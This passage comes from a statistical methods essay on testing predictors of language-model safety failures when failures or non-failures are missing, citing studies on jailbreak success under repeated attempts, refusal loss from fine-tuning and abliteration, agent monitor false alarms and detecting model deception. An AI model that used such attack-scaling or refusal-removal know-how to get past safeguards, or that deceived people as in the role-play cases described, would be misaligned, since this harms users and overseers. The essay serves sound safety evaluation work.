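*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same results with both a graded outcome and a cut-off. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models. They fitted probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Their predictor is the share of the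 original separation that remains at the last token before the answer begins. The graded outcome is the rise in harmful compliance, the share of 288 harmful requests that the model answers. The cut-off counts a rise of at least 10 percentage points as weakened refusal.

Each model has 15 versions made with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the AUROC at three cut-offs for four of the models, with the number of versions above the cut-off in brackets.

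| Model | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Spearman's ρ with the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 (9) | 1.00 (9) | 1.00 (9) | −0.84 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.95 (8) | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 (1) | −0.88 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.00 (9) | 1.00 (7) | 0.96 (5) | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 (9) | 1.00 (9) | 0.78 (3) | −0.69 |

The correlations are negative because versions that kept less of the separation complied more. Gemma's AUROC is perfect at the 15-point cut-off, but only one version is above it, so a random ranking would also give a perfect AUROC one time in 15. No Gemma version is above 20 points, so the AUROC would be undefined at that cut-off. The rank correlation uses all 15 versions and doesn't depend on a cut-off. For Qwen3-32B, the AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.78 as the cut-off rises, so the probe separates the two groups perfectly at the lowest cut-off but ranks versions less well within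 the upper group. Cao and colleagues call the graded relation "the better summary" because, in three of the eight models, versions close to the cut-off left only a narrow gap between the two groups.

The study also contains two real single-class groups. The researchers retrained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B nine times each, and refusal weakened in all 18 versions. AUROC is undefined in both groups, but the published values are enough to calculate a rank correlation. It is about 0.09 for Llama and −0.21 for Qwen, compared with −0.84 and −0.72 for the LoRA versions of the same models. Each group has only nine versions, and the predictor ranges only from 0.23 to 0.26 in the Llama group. A graded outcome makes the calculation possible, but a relation that is strong over the full range can be too weak to detect among failures alone.

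Pooling different models would also be risky. Although the predictor ranks versions of one model well, the same value corresponds to different rises in compliance in different models. Five Gemma versions whose compliance rose by at most 8 points kept 42% to 50% of the separation, while Qwen3-32B versions whose compliance rose by 11 to 20 points kept 57% to 76%.

Harm scores can also help with Example B if the runs include near misses. A grader could distinguish between runs that didn't fail by giving a 0 if the agent never considered a destructive command, a 1 if it planned one, and a 2 if it wrote one but asked for permission first.

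### Several samples per prompt

A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce harmful output once and a refusal the next time. Suppose the red team in Example A goes back and samples 20 outputs for each of the 60 prompts:

| | Failures | Non-failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 flagged prompts | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 10 unflagged prompts | 180 | 20 | 90% |

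The odds ratio is (990/10)/(180/20) = 11. At these rates, one sample per prompt would produce 60 failures out of 60 with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.90¹⁰, or 21%, so the original result is not surprising.

Treating the 1,200 samples as independent gives a 95% interval of 5 to 24 for the odds ratio. That interval is misleading because the predictor gave one flag per prompt, so the test contains 60 cases. Two very different data sets fit the same table:

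| | Non-failures spread out | Non-failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged prompts | 10 fail 18 times out of 20 | 9 always fail, 1 never fails |
| Flagged prompts | 40 always fail, 10 fail 19 times | 49 always fail, 1 fails 10 times |
| Odds ratio | 11 | 11 |
| Concordance over prompts | 1.00 | 0.54 |

In the first data set, every unflagged prompt fails less often than every flagged one. In the second, the evidence comes almost entirely from one harmless prompt. A useless predictor would have had a 10/60 (17%) chance of leaving that prompt unflagged. Resampling whole prompts reveals the difference. If the analyst repeatedly samples ten unflagged prompts with replacement from the second data set, 35% of these samples miss the harmless prompt, and the odds ratio is then zero or undefined.

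A regression can allow for this by giving each prompt its own deviation from the average, as in

log-odds of failure for prompt i = α + βxᵢ + uᵢ

where uᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. A beta-binomial regression does the same job. In both models, more samples per prompt measure each prompt's failure rate more precisely, but only more prompts can show whether the predictor works in general.

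Repeated sampling often reveals failures in models that look safe. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries to five models without a jailbreak. They first took one answer per query, always choosing the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random samples per query.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
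| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling raises the number of Olmo-3-7B queries with a failure from one to 56, which is enough to test a predictor. For Llama-3.2-1B, almost every query produces at least one harmful answer, so that outcome barely varies. The share of harmful samples per query can still vary, because one query can fail a thousand times more often than another even when both fail at least once in 10,000 samples. This share is also less sensitive to a judge's false alarms, which build up over repeated tries.

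Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how the share of broken prompts grows with the number of attempts. They assume that each prompt i has a fixed probability θᵢ of breaking the model on any attempt, and that these probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. A prompt resists N independent attempts with probability (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives, for large N,

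share of prompts broken after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values that they use in a simulation, an average attempt succeeds 9% of the time. About 74% of prompts break within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000. If every prompt had the same 9% rate, practically all of them would break within 100. The curve rises slowly because the prompts that remain are the resistant ones, and α determines how quickly they give way.

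Feng and colleagues fit α and β to the number of successes per prompt, then start from the share s that broke within n attempts:

predicted share after N attempts = 1 − (1 − s) × (n/N)^α

The beta model was tested on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never be broken. Its average error was 12.04 points. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, which randomly changes letters in the prompt, the true share was 92.6%. The beta model predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

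The same attack was less successful than its rival ADV-LLM on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. A safety predictor could likewise look good for one number of attempts and poor for another. Testing a predictor against the success rate per attempt is therefore better than testing it against whether the attack succeeded on a prompt within a set number of attempts.

The beta model assumes that attempts on a prompt are independent, and its parameters apply only to one combination of requests, attack, target and judge. It also requires outcomes that vary. If no attempt succeeds, the likelihood keeps rising as α shrinks toward zero, and the fitted model predicts that no attempt on any prompt will ever succeed. No attempt has succeeded in Example B, so repeated sampling has not yet revealed any difference between its scenarios.

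### Attempts until the first failure

Many attackers stop as soon as a prompt works. If they recorded how many attempts each prompt took, that number is a graded outcome. Suppose all 60 prompts in Example A broke the model, some on the first attempt and others after hundreds. For any two prompts with different numbers, a good risk score should be higher for the one that took fewer attempts. The number of steps an agent takes before issuing a destructive command is a similar outcome.

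Some prompts may never produce a failure within the budget. Their times are censored, so the tester knows only that a failure would have taken longer. A prompt that produced a failure on attempt 3 ranks ahead of one that produced none in 10 attempts, but a prompt that produced a failure on attempt 5 can't be compared with one that the tester abandoned after 2. Two censored prompts can't be compared either, so a test without failures provides no usable pairs.

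The Cox model, the standard regression for such data, leads to the same conclusion. Its partial likelihood multiplies one factor for each failure:

exp(βxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ)

The sum runs over all prompts that had not broken before that attempt, so the factor is the probability that prompt i is the next to break. With 60 failures at different times, the product depends on the slope β, so β can be estimated. With no failures there are no factors, and the partial likelihood is 1 for every slope. The partial likelihood is also the same for every slope if all 60 prompts break on the first attempt, because they did not fail in any order.

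Separation can occur here too. If every flagged prompt breaks before every unflagged one, the likelihood keeps rising as the slope increases, so the slope estimate is infinite, though the direction of the effect is clear.

The number of attempts before a prompt first succeeds is a noisy measure of risk. If attempts are independent, a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, but half of such prompts succeed within 69. When success is rare, a prompt with success probability p₁ succeeds before one with probability p₂ about p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of the time. A prompt that is twice as likely to succeed as another therefore succeeds first in only about 67% of comparisons, so even a perfect predictor would disagree with the observed order for a third of such pairs. If the budget allows, sampling every prompt the same number of times gives a more precise outcome than stopping at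 the first success.

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) use the prompt to predict the number of samples until the first unsafe response. They aim for a lower bound on this number that holds for 90% of new prompts. They first train a model to predict quantiles of this number. On separate calibration prompts, they then estimate how often the first unsafe response comes before the predicted quantile, and choose the highest quantile level for which this estimate is at most 10%.

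Sampling every calibration prompt until it fails would take too many samples, so the method chooses at random which prompts to sample. It samples each chosen prompt up to a preset limit and weights it by one divided by its chance of selection. Both that chance and the limit depend only on the prompt. If they also depended on the responses, the estimate would be biased. This would happen, for example, if a red team gave up early on prompts that looked safe.

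Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts, each the beginning of a sentence. A small Llama model completed them about 30 million times in total, and a toxicity classifier labeled the completions. The calibrated bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every sampling budget, while the uncalibrated model's bounds were too cautious. The guarantee holds even if successive responses to a prompt depend on each other, as they do when an attacker adapts.

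The guarantee doesn't show that the model can rank prompts. A single bound for every prompt, set at the right level, would also hold for 90% of them. The guarantee is an average over all prompts, so it may fail for a group chosen for its low bounds. It also assumes that the classifier's labels are correct and that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Output probabilities

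A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A tester with access to these numbers can calculate the probability of a harmful answer that the model has never produced. Even if none of the 300 runs in Example B fails, a destructive command might have a probability of one in a billion in one scenario and one in 10,000 in another. The tester can then compare the predictor's scores with those probabilities.

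Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to forecast failures in deployment from tests that may contain none. The elicitation probability p of a query is the probability that the model's answer shows a certain behavior. Among many queries, the one with the highest p poses the greatest risk, and the highest p tends to grow with the number of queries. To predict this growth, the researchers convert each probability to a score:

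ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If their distribution has what statisticians call a Gumbel tail, then

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. To forecast the worst of n queries, it sets the share to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts ψ back to a probability.

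Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 1,000. The logarithm of the probability then halves between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. If the trend continues in a straight line, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast probability for the worst query is then 3% among 10,000 queries and 18% among 100,000.

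Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72%.

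The results were better for some other outcomes. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between two actions in multiple-choice questions under thousands of system prompts. The average logarithmic error was 0.19, or a factor of about 1.5, on questions where no tested system prompt made the misaligned action the more likely choice.

These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and they are sensitive to chance because they are based on ten values. Most of the experiments on dangerous substances also measured the probability of one specific sentence, so a model that would give the same instructions in other words could look safe. As a check, the researchers repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the model would use the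 key word in more than half of its answers to the worst query.

To cover all harmful answers instead of one sentence, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations away from refusal, sample answers from that version and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's probability of a harmful answer. For example, if 150 of 500 answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is (150/500)/5,000 = 0.00006. Ordinary sampling would need about 17,000 answers to find one such failure. In the researchers' tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. It requires access to the model's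 weights. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so each estimate applies only to the exact wording tested.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, instead of an estimate. Its algorithm builds a tree of possible answers token by token, explores the branches whose activations point toward harmful content, and adds up the probabilities of the branches that a checker labels harmful. The search may miss harmful answers but never counts one twice, so the total can't exceed the true probability. For a request for the ingredients of an explosive, ordinary sampling from a small Llama model produced no harmful answers, and the exact interval ran from 0% to 5.2%. With the same number of generated tokens,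 the algorithm gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million.

A positive lower bound disproves the claim that a model never fails, which 300 clean runs can't do. It is less useful for testing a predictor, because a prompt with a higher bound may only have been easier to search. The bound also depends on the sampling settings. In this example, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes answers less random, reduced the bound by a factor of about a trillion. The checker in this experiment only looked for the names of three chemicals, so it would have counted a refusal that mentioned one as harmful.

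Many commercial models don't reveal their output probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates the probability of rare events from the outputs alone, using a graded measure of severity. The method draws random prompts, keeps those with the most severe outputs, and generates variations of them that meet the same severity threshold. It then repeats the selection and variation with a higher threshold. If each round keeps the top tenth, and after three rounds 30% of the prompts reach the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003.

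The researchers applied this method to excessively long and repetitive answers, and estimated the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The method suits length because ordinary answers vary in length. If a judge scored every refusal as zero, the algorithm would have no way to choose which prompts to keep. The estimates apply only to the artificial distribution the prompts come from, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

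### Objections to changing the outcome

The most serious objection is that a graded outcome may measure something else. A harm score that rewards detail could mostly reflect the length of the answer, and a predictor that recognizes prompts with long answers would then appear to predict harm. The severity of failures also differs from the risk of failing. If another model has both failures and non-failures, a tester can partly answer this objection by checking that the graded outcome separates the two on that model, and that the predictor is related in the same direction to the graded outcome and to failure. Cao and colleagues had such data, since their fine-tuned models answered some harmful requests and refused others. The probe's score separated the two groups with a median AUROC between 0.70 and 0.96, depending on the model, so their graded result is not the only evidence for the probe.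 If no such data exist, the report should claim only that the predictor tracks severity, or whatever else the tester measured.

The new outcome can be saturated too. All 60 outputs may get the top harm score, or all 60 prompts may work on the first attempt. In one combination that Feng and colleagues tested, every request had broken the model within 1,000 attempts. A histogram of the graded outcome will show any saturation before the analysis begins.

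Judge errors also affect the measured correlation between predictor and harm. Random errors weaken it. If two gradings of the same outputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.42. Shared errors are worse because they can create a correlation where none exists, for example if both the predictor and the judge react to alarming words. A second judge is a partial safeguard. In Cao and colleagues' study, two judges from different model families agreed on 98.7% of answers from the LoRA versions, and the conclusions held under both. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

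A tester who is free to switch outcomes can keep switching until the predictor looks good. Four kinds of outcome with three versions each make 12 analyses. If these were independent, a useless predictor would have a 46% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level in at least one. Analyses of the same prompts are usually correlated, which lowers this chance but leaves it above 5%.

Testers can avoid this problem by naming the fallback outcome before the test. In Example A, they could plan that if fewer than five prompts pass or fewer than five fail, the main result will be the Spearman correlation between the predictor's score and the share of each prompt's 20 samples that fail. They would get the interval by resampling prompts. This rule doesn't favor the predictor, because the switch depends only on the number of failures. For the same reason, a tester who forgot to plan can still choose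 a new outcome fairly after seeing that all 60 prompts failed, provided nobody has yet compared the predictor with any of the candidate outcomes.

If someone has already made that comparison, the report should label the analysis exploratory and list every outcome and cut-off the tester tried. If a result looks promising, the tester can then make that analysis the planned main analysis of a test on new prompts.

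## Obtaining the missing outcome

A graded outcome can't replace the missing one, but an analyst can obtain the missing outcome in several ways. Methods that take less work usually rest on stronger assumptions. Running more cases of the same kind requires very few assumptions but may take thousands of runs. Constructing cases with the missing outcome is quick, but a predictor may then do well just by detecting the constructed cases.

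### More cases of the same kind

If a share r of cases has the missing outcome, n independent cases include at least one such case with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table gives the number of cases a tester needs.

| Share with the missing outcome | For a 95% chance of one | For a 95% chance of five | To find 100, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 89 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 99 | 303 | 3,333 |
| 1% | 299 | 913 | 10,000 |

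If 3% of the red team's prompts in Example A are actually harmless, 99 new prompts will probably produce at least one non-failure, and about 300 will probably produce the five that some evaluations require. As before, repeated runs of one scenario count for less than new prompts.

A tester can also keep testing until the fifth non-failure appears. This doesn't bias the estimates of the predictor's error rates, because the decision to stop depends on the outcomes and not on the predictor. It does slightly inflate the estimated share of non-failures, since the last case is always a non-failure. If the fifth one appears at prompt 161, the unbiased estimate is 4/160, or 2.5%, instead of 5/161, or 3.1%.

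Medical statisticians recommend far more than five cases of each outcome. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large data set, and they recommend at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events, and preferably more than 250 of each.

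Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. They calculate the sample size for a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital, assuming that 43% do and that the AUROC is 0.77. Estimating the AUROC with a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients. Checking calibration requires 949, of whom 408 deteriorate. If 95% of cases were failures, an AUROC interval of the same width would require about 1,780 cases under the standard formula, including 89 non-failures.

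### Easier or harder cases

When only one prompt in 1,000 has the missing outcome, changing the difficulty is more practical. For Example A, the red team could use a weaker attack or a more resistant model. For Example B, the tester could write harder scenarios or use a less careful agent. The number of failure-success pairs is largest when half the cases fail. Sixty prompts then give 30 × 30 = 900 pairs, compared with 57 × 3 = 171 when 95% fail. A small pilot is enough to find a suitable difficulty, as long as nobody looks at the predictor's scores while choosing it.

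A test can put too much pressure on the models it evaluates. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor questions a model over several turns and a judge rates the model's behavior. A weak auditor put too little pressure on the models. With GPT-5 as the auditor, even the safe models scored so low that the differences between them collapsed.

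The tester should also obtain both outcomes within a single difficulty level. Suppose instead that the 60 prompts in Example A all succeed with a jailbreak, and the model refuses all 60 without it. This gives 3,600 pairs, but a predictor that only detects jailbreak text would have an AUROC of 1 even though it can't predict which jailbreaks work.

Results at one level may not apply to another. The internal score that Luo and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.220 on Llama but 0.491 on Mistral with the same disguised requests. The AUROC on Llama also varied by attack, from 0.19 for GCG, which appends an optimized string of characters, to 0.48 for PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. A predictor that works on moderately strong attacks could therefore fail on the very strong ones in Example A. If its AUROC stays steady as the failure rate rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, we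 have some reason to expect similar performance near 100%, but that is still an extrapolation.

### Sampling by outcome from a larger pool

Sometimes the missing outcome already exists in a log. Suppose that after a year of use, the logs for the agent in Example B contain 100,000 runs with known outcomes, of which 200 are failures. The predictor is a large model that reads whole transcripts, so scoring every run would cost too much. The analyst can instead score all 200 failures and a random sample of 400 of the 99,800 non-failures, which epidemiologists call a case-control study.

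Recall, the false alarm rate and AUROC need no correction, because sampling within each outcome leaves the distribution of scores for that outcome unchanged. Precision and calibration do need one. For logistic regression, let a₁ be the share of failures in the sample and a₀ the share of non-failures. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, use Bayes' rule to show that

log-odds in the sample = log-odds in the pool + log(a₁/a₀)

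The last term is the same for every value of the predictor, so it changes the intercept but not the slope. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), logistic regression is the only model of its type with this property. Here a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 400/99,800, so the intercept shifts by 5.5. A run with a 50% probability of failure in the sample has a probability of only 0.4% in the pool.

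If the analyst doesn't know the sampling shares, the sample alone can't provide the intercept or the overall failure rate. *Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data* (2024) shows that an average from the whole population can supply the missing information. For example, suppose the mean risk score is 0.80 for sampled failures, 0.30 for sampled non-failures and 0.31 for all runs. The failure rate must then be (0.31 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30), or 2%. Even with the right shares, ordinary logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, according to King and Zeng (2001), who recommend corrections in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*.

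Changing the ratio of cases to controls in the sample leaves the slope unchanged only if the logistic model is correct. Fithian and Hastie give an invented example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A regression that omits this interaction gives oatmeal an odds ratio of about 4.0 in the full population. In a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the same regression gives 0.44, so oatmeal appears to protect everyone. *Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers* (2025) also notes that the slopes of a wrong model depend on the ratio of cases to controls. A regression with a single flag avoids this problem because it fits each group's failure rate exactly. With several predictors, the analyst should check whether the slopes change when the ratio does.

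Selection must also depend only on the outcome. If reviewers read only flagged runs, recall appears to be 100%.

### Failures compared with unlabeled cases

A log may contain plenty of runs but no outcome labels. The analyst can still compare known failures with a random background sample, some of which are failures too. Let A be the AUROC for known failures against background cases, and c the share of failures in the background. If the known failures are typical, a comparison with a hidden failure is a coin flip, so

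A = c × ½ + (1 − c) × AUROC

and therefore

AUROC = (A − c/2) / (1 − c)

With A = 0.75 and c = 0.2, the corrected AUROC is 0.65/0.8 = 0.81. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, prove this formula and give a similar one for the false alarm rate:

false alarm rate = (share of background flagged − c × recall) / (1 − c)

In Example A, recall is 83%. If the predictor also flags 30% of a background sample and c is 20%, its false alarm rate is (0.30 − 0.167)/0.8, or 17%.

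The result depends strongly on c, as the following values for A = 0.75 show:

| Share of failures in the background | Corrected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.86 |
| 40% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

An analyst who is free to guess c can thus make a mediocre predictor look excellent. The best way to estimate c is to label a random sample of the background, but this also produces labeled non-failures, and with enough of those the correction is unnecessary. The correction is most useful when a reliable estimate of c already exists and labeling is expensive.

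Errors among the known failures matter as well. If only a share b of them are real, Jain and colleagues' formula becomes

AUROC = (A − (1 − b + c)/2) / (b − c)

With b = 0.9, the corrected AUROC in the example rises from 0.81 to 0.86. If the judge were as poor as StrongREJECT was on the attacks described earlier, b would be 0.22, and the formula would divide by 0.02.

The key assumption is that the known failures are a random sample of all failures. This is often false, because a red team's successes come from deliberate attacks, while hidden failures in a log may come from ordinary users. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* deals with a similar mismatch, except that its known cases are safe runs. In four combinations of data set and monitor, 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms were false, and the researchers wanted to find these false alarms using a small set of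 runs known to be safe. But the monitor had passed all the known safe runs and flagged all the safe runs they were looking for, so the two groups differed in exactly the features the monitor responds to.

Their method shifts the known safe runs toward the monitor's alarm boundary and combines the rankings of several models. Its average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.644, at least 5 percentage points above eight standard methods for such data. Within the first 5% of alarms reviewed, it found a third more false alarms than the best of those methods. The method is useful for deciding which alarms to review first, but the researchers still needed true labels to measure its performance.

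### Constructed cases

If no pool contains the missing outcome, researchers can create it. Gautam and colleagues did this to check whether their scoring method responds to a known difference in safety. They compared models of three sizes with "abliterated" versions of the same models, which lacked the internal direction that drives refusals. They ran each version ten times on each of eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. With the largest local auditor and judge, the AUROC for telling safe runs from abliterated ones was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. It was at least 0.89 with every reliable pairing of auditor and judge.

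The same design could supply failures for Example B. The analyst would run an abliterated copy of the agent through the same 30 scenarios and check whether the predictor scores the copy's failures higher than the original agent's clean runs. Because both agents run the same scenarios, the predictor can't tell failures from clean runs by topic.

The models still differ, however. Ten safe and ten abliterated runs form 100 pairs, but every pair compares the same two models. A predictor that reads activations might detect the abliteration itself and would then get a perfect AUROC without recognizing any harmful act. Comparing the abliterated agent's failures with its own clean runs avoids this problem. Gautam and colleagues point out that their contrast measures differences due to refusal training, "not all unsafe behavior", so it would not cover an agent that deletes the wrong files through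 carelessness.

### Failures that depend on intent

Constructing failures is hardest when the label depends on what the model believes or wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three obstacles:

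- **Reflex or strategy.** A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice misleads Alice, but it is probably following a learned trigger rather than trying to change her beliefs. To tell the difference, researchers have to test how the behavior changes in related situations.
- **Role-play.** In one public test, the model plays a secret agent who has to answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its posture and its racing pulse, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked who was likely to write prompts from this test, it often named AI researchers.
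- **Changed beliefs.** A prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept to that identity even when the researchers told it to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues think that the prompt may have changed what it believed, in which case its answer was not a lie.

Smith and colleagues also consider five workarounds. Detecting statements that the model knows to be false removes the need to establish intent, but researchers must still establish what the model believes. Labels based on the model's written reasoning work for models that spell out their plans, but they count all unspoken deception as honest. Fine-tuning a model to deceive may only teach it a reflex, and researchers would still have to verify any belief they tried to implant. Deception found in ordinary use has even more possible explanations. The last workaround is to hope that detectors trained on simple cases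 generalize. Smith and colleagues accept that this may work, but nobody can check without real examples. They conclude that the workarounds are valuable but "insufficient alone".

This argument is strongest for failures defined by intent, such as deception, where collecting more transcripts doesn't help if nobody can tell which ones are deceptive. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may offer clearer evidence of deception than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. A destructive command, by contrast, is a failure whatever the agent meant by it, so a tester can label it without determining what the agent believes.

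### Recognizing the source instead of the failure

The greatest risk in adding examples of the missing class is that they come from a different source than the rest of the data. A predictor can then get a high AUROC just by detecting the red team's style, as it can when Examples A and B are combined.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect with 105,000 prompts from 17 sources. Six sources contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so knowing that a prompt came from one of those 11 sources was enough to label it. Fomin trained probes on a Llama model's activations to detect malicious prompts. With ordinary cross-validation, where every source appears in both the training and the test data, AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when each source was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.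 A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from the Llama model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy.

Accuracy also fell by about 12.5 points on five sources with a real mixture of labels, so single-class sources were not the only cause. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the data or removing the directions that identify a source, changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Fomin found that the directions that identify a source partly overlap with those that indicate malicious content, which may be why removing them doesn't help.

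A difference in processing can have the same effect as a difference in source. In one test, Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, for example in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. A simple measure of how evenly the characters were distributed then separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.997, compared with 0.513 on unencoded prompts. Their internal score reached 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts, but fell to about 0.5 when they encoded both classes.

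Adding benign prompts also changes the question from whether the model will fail to whether the request is harmful. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which Llama refused. A probe for harmful requests gave it a score of 0.998, and a probe for unsafe responses gave it 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the refusal was safe. If the missing class consists only of benign prompts, the first probe would look like an excellent predictor of failure, even though it can't tell whether the model will refuse a harmful request.

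The same study compared probes with a pool of judges. The probes had a higher AUROC for harmful requests (0.98 against 0.90) but not for unsafe behavior (0.83 against 0.84). Li and colleagues conclude that detecting harmful input does not validate predictions of behavior, but not that behavior is unpredictable. A probe trained on response labels reached 0.983 on Llama, and 0.973 on harmful requests alone. The labels came from AI judges, so the judges' errors affect these figures.

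### Checking for source effects

Matched pairs are the best protection because they make the two classes alike in everything except the outcome. Luo and colleagues put 100 harmful and 100 benign requests into the same five types of jailbreak wrapper, in equal proportions, so the wrapper type couldn't be used to predict whether a request was harmful. To test predictions of failure, they compared the wrapped harmful requests that succeeded with those that didn't.

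For Example A, the red team could edit each successful prompt as little as possible until the model refuses it. This gives 60 pairs, each with a failure and a non-failure on the same topic. A useless predictor would give the failure the higher score in about 30 pairs, and 39 or more would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.03). The analyst should check that the edits don't follow a consistent pattern. If the red team always deletes a sentence, the non-failures will be shorter, and a predictor that gives longer prompts higher scores will rank every pair correctly.

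A baseline that uses only length or style can detect such patterns. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, which varied the persona in the conversation, response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would be no better than a word count. Of the four models, only Mistral had a probe that beat the length baseline, by 2.5 points. In Luo and colleagues' data, a length-only classifier had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62, so length can't explain their main results.

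The baseline should also include details that seem irrelevant. Li and colleagues found that, in their original test, item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. They fixed the numbering and kept all copies of a request together before obtaining the figure of 0.983.

Finally, the analyst should report a separate AUROC for each source that has both outcomes, for the same reason as within tasks. In Luo and colleagues' data, comparing each attack only with others in the same type of wrapper raised the AUROC from 0.220 to 0.333, so differences between wrappers explained only part of the reversal.

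If a source has only one outcome, the report can still give its recall or false alarm rate. These are some of Fomin's results for sources that he left out of training, with malicious prompts as the positive class:

| Source | Class | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Malicious | 98.9% | |
| AdvBench | Malicious | 90.8% | |
| HarmBench | Malicious | 42.8% | |
| Enron emails | Benign | | 17.4% |
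| Dolly | Benign | | 0.4% |

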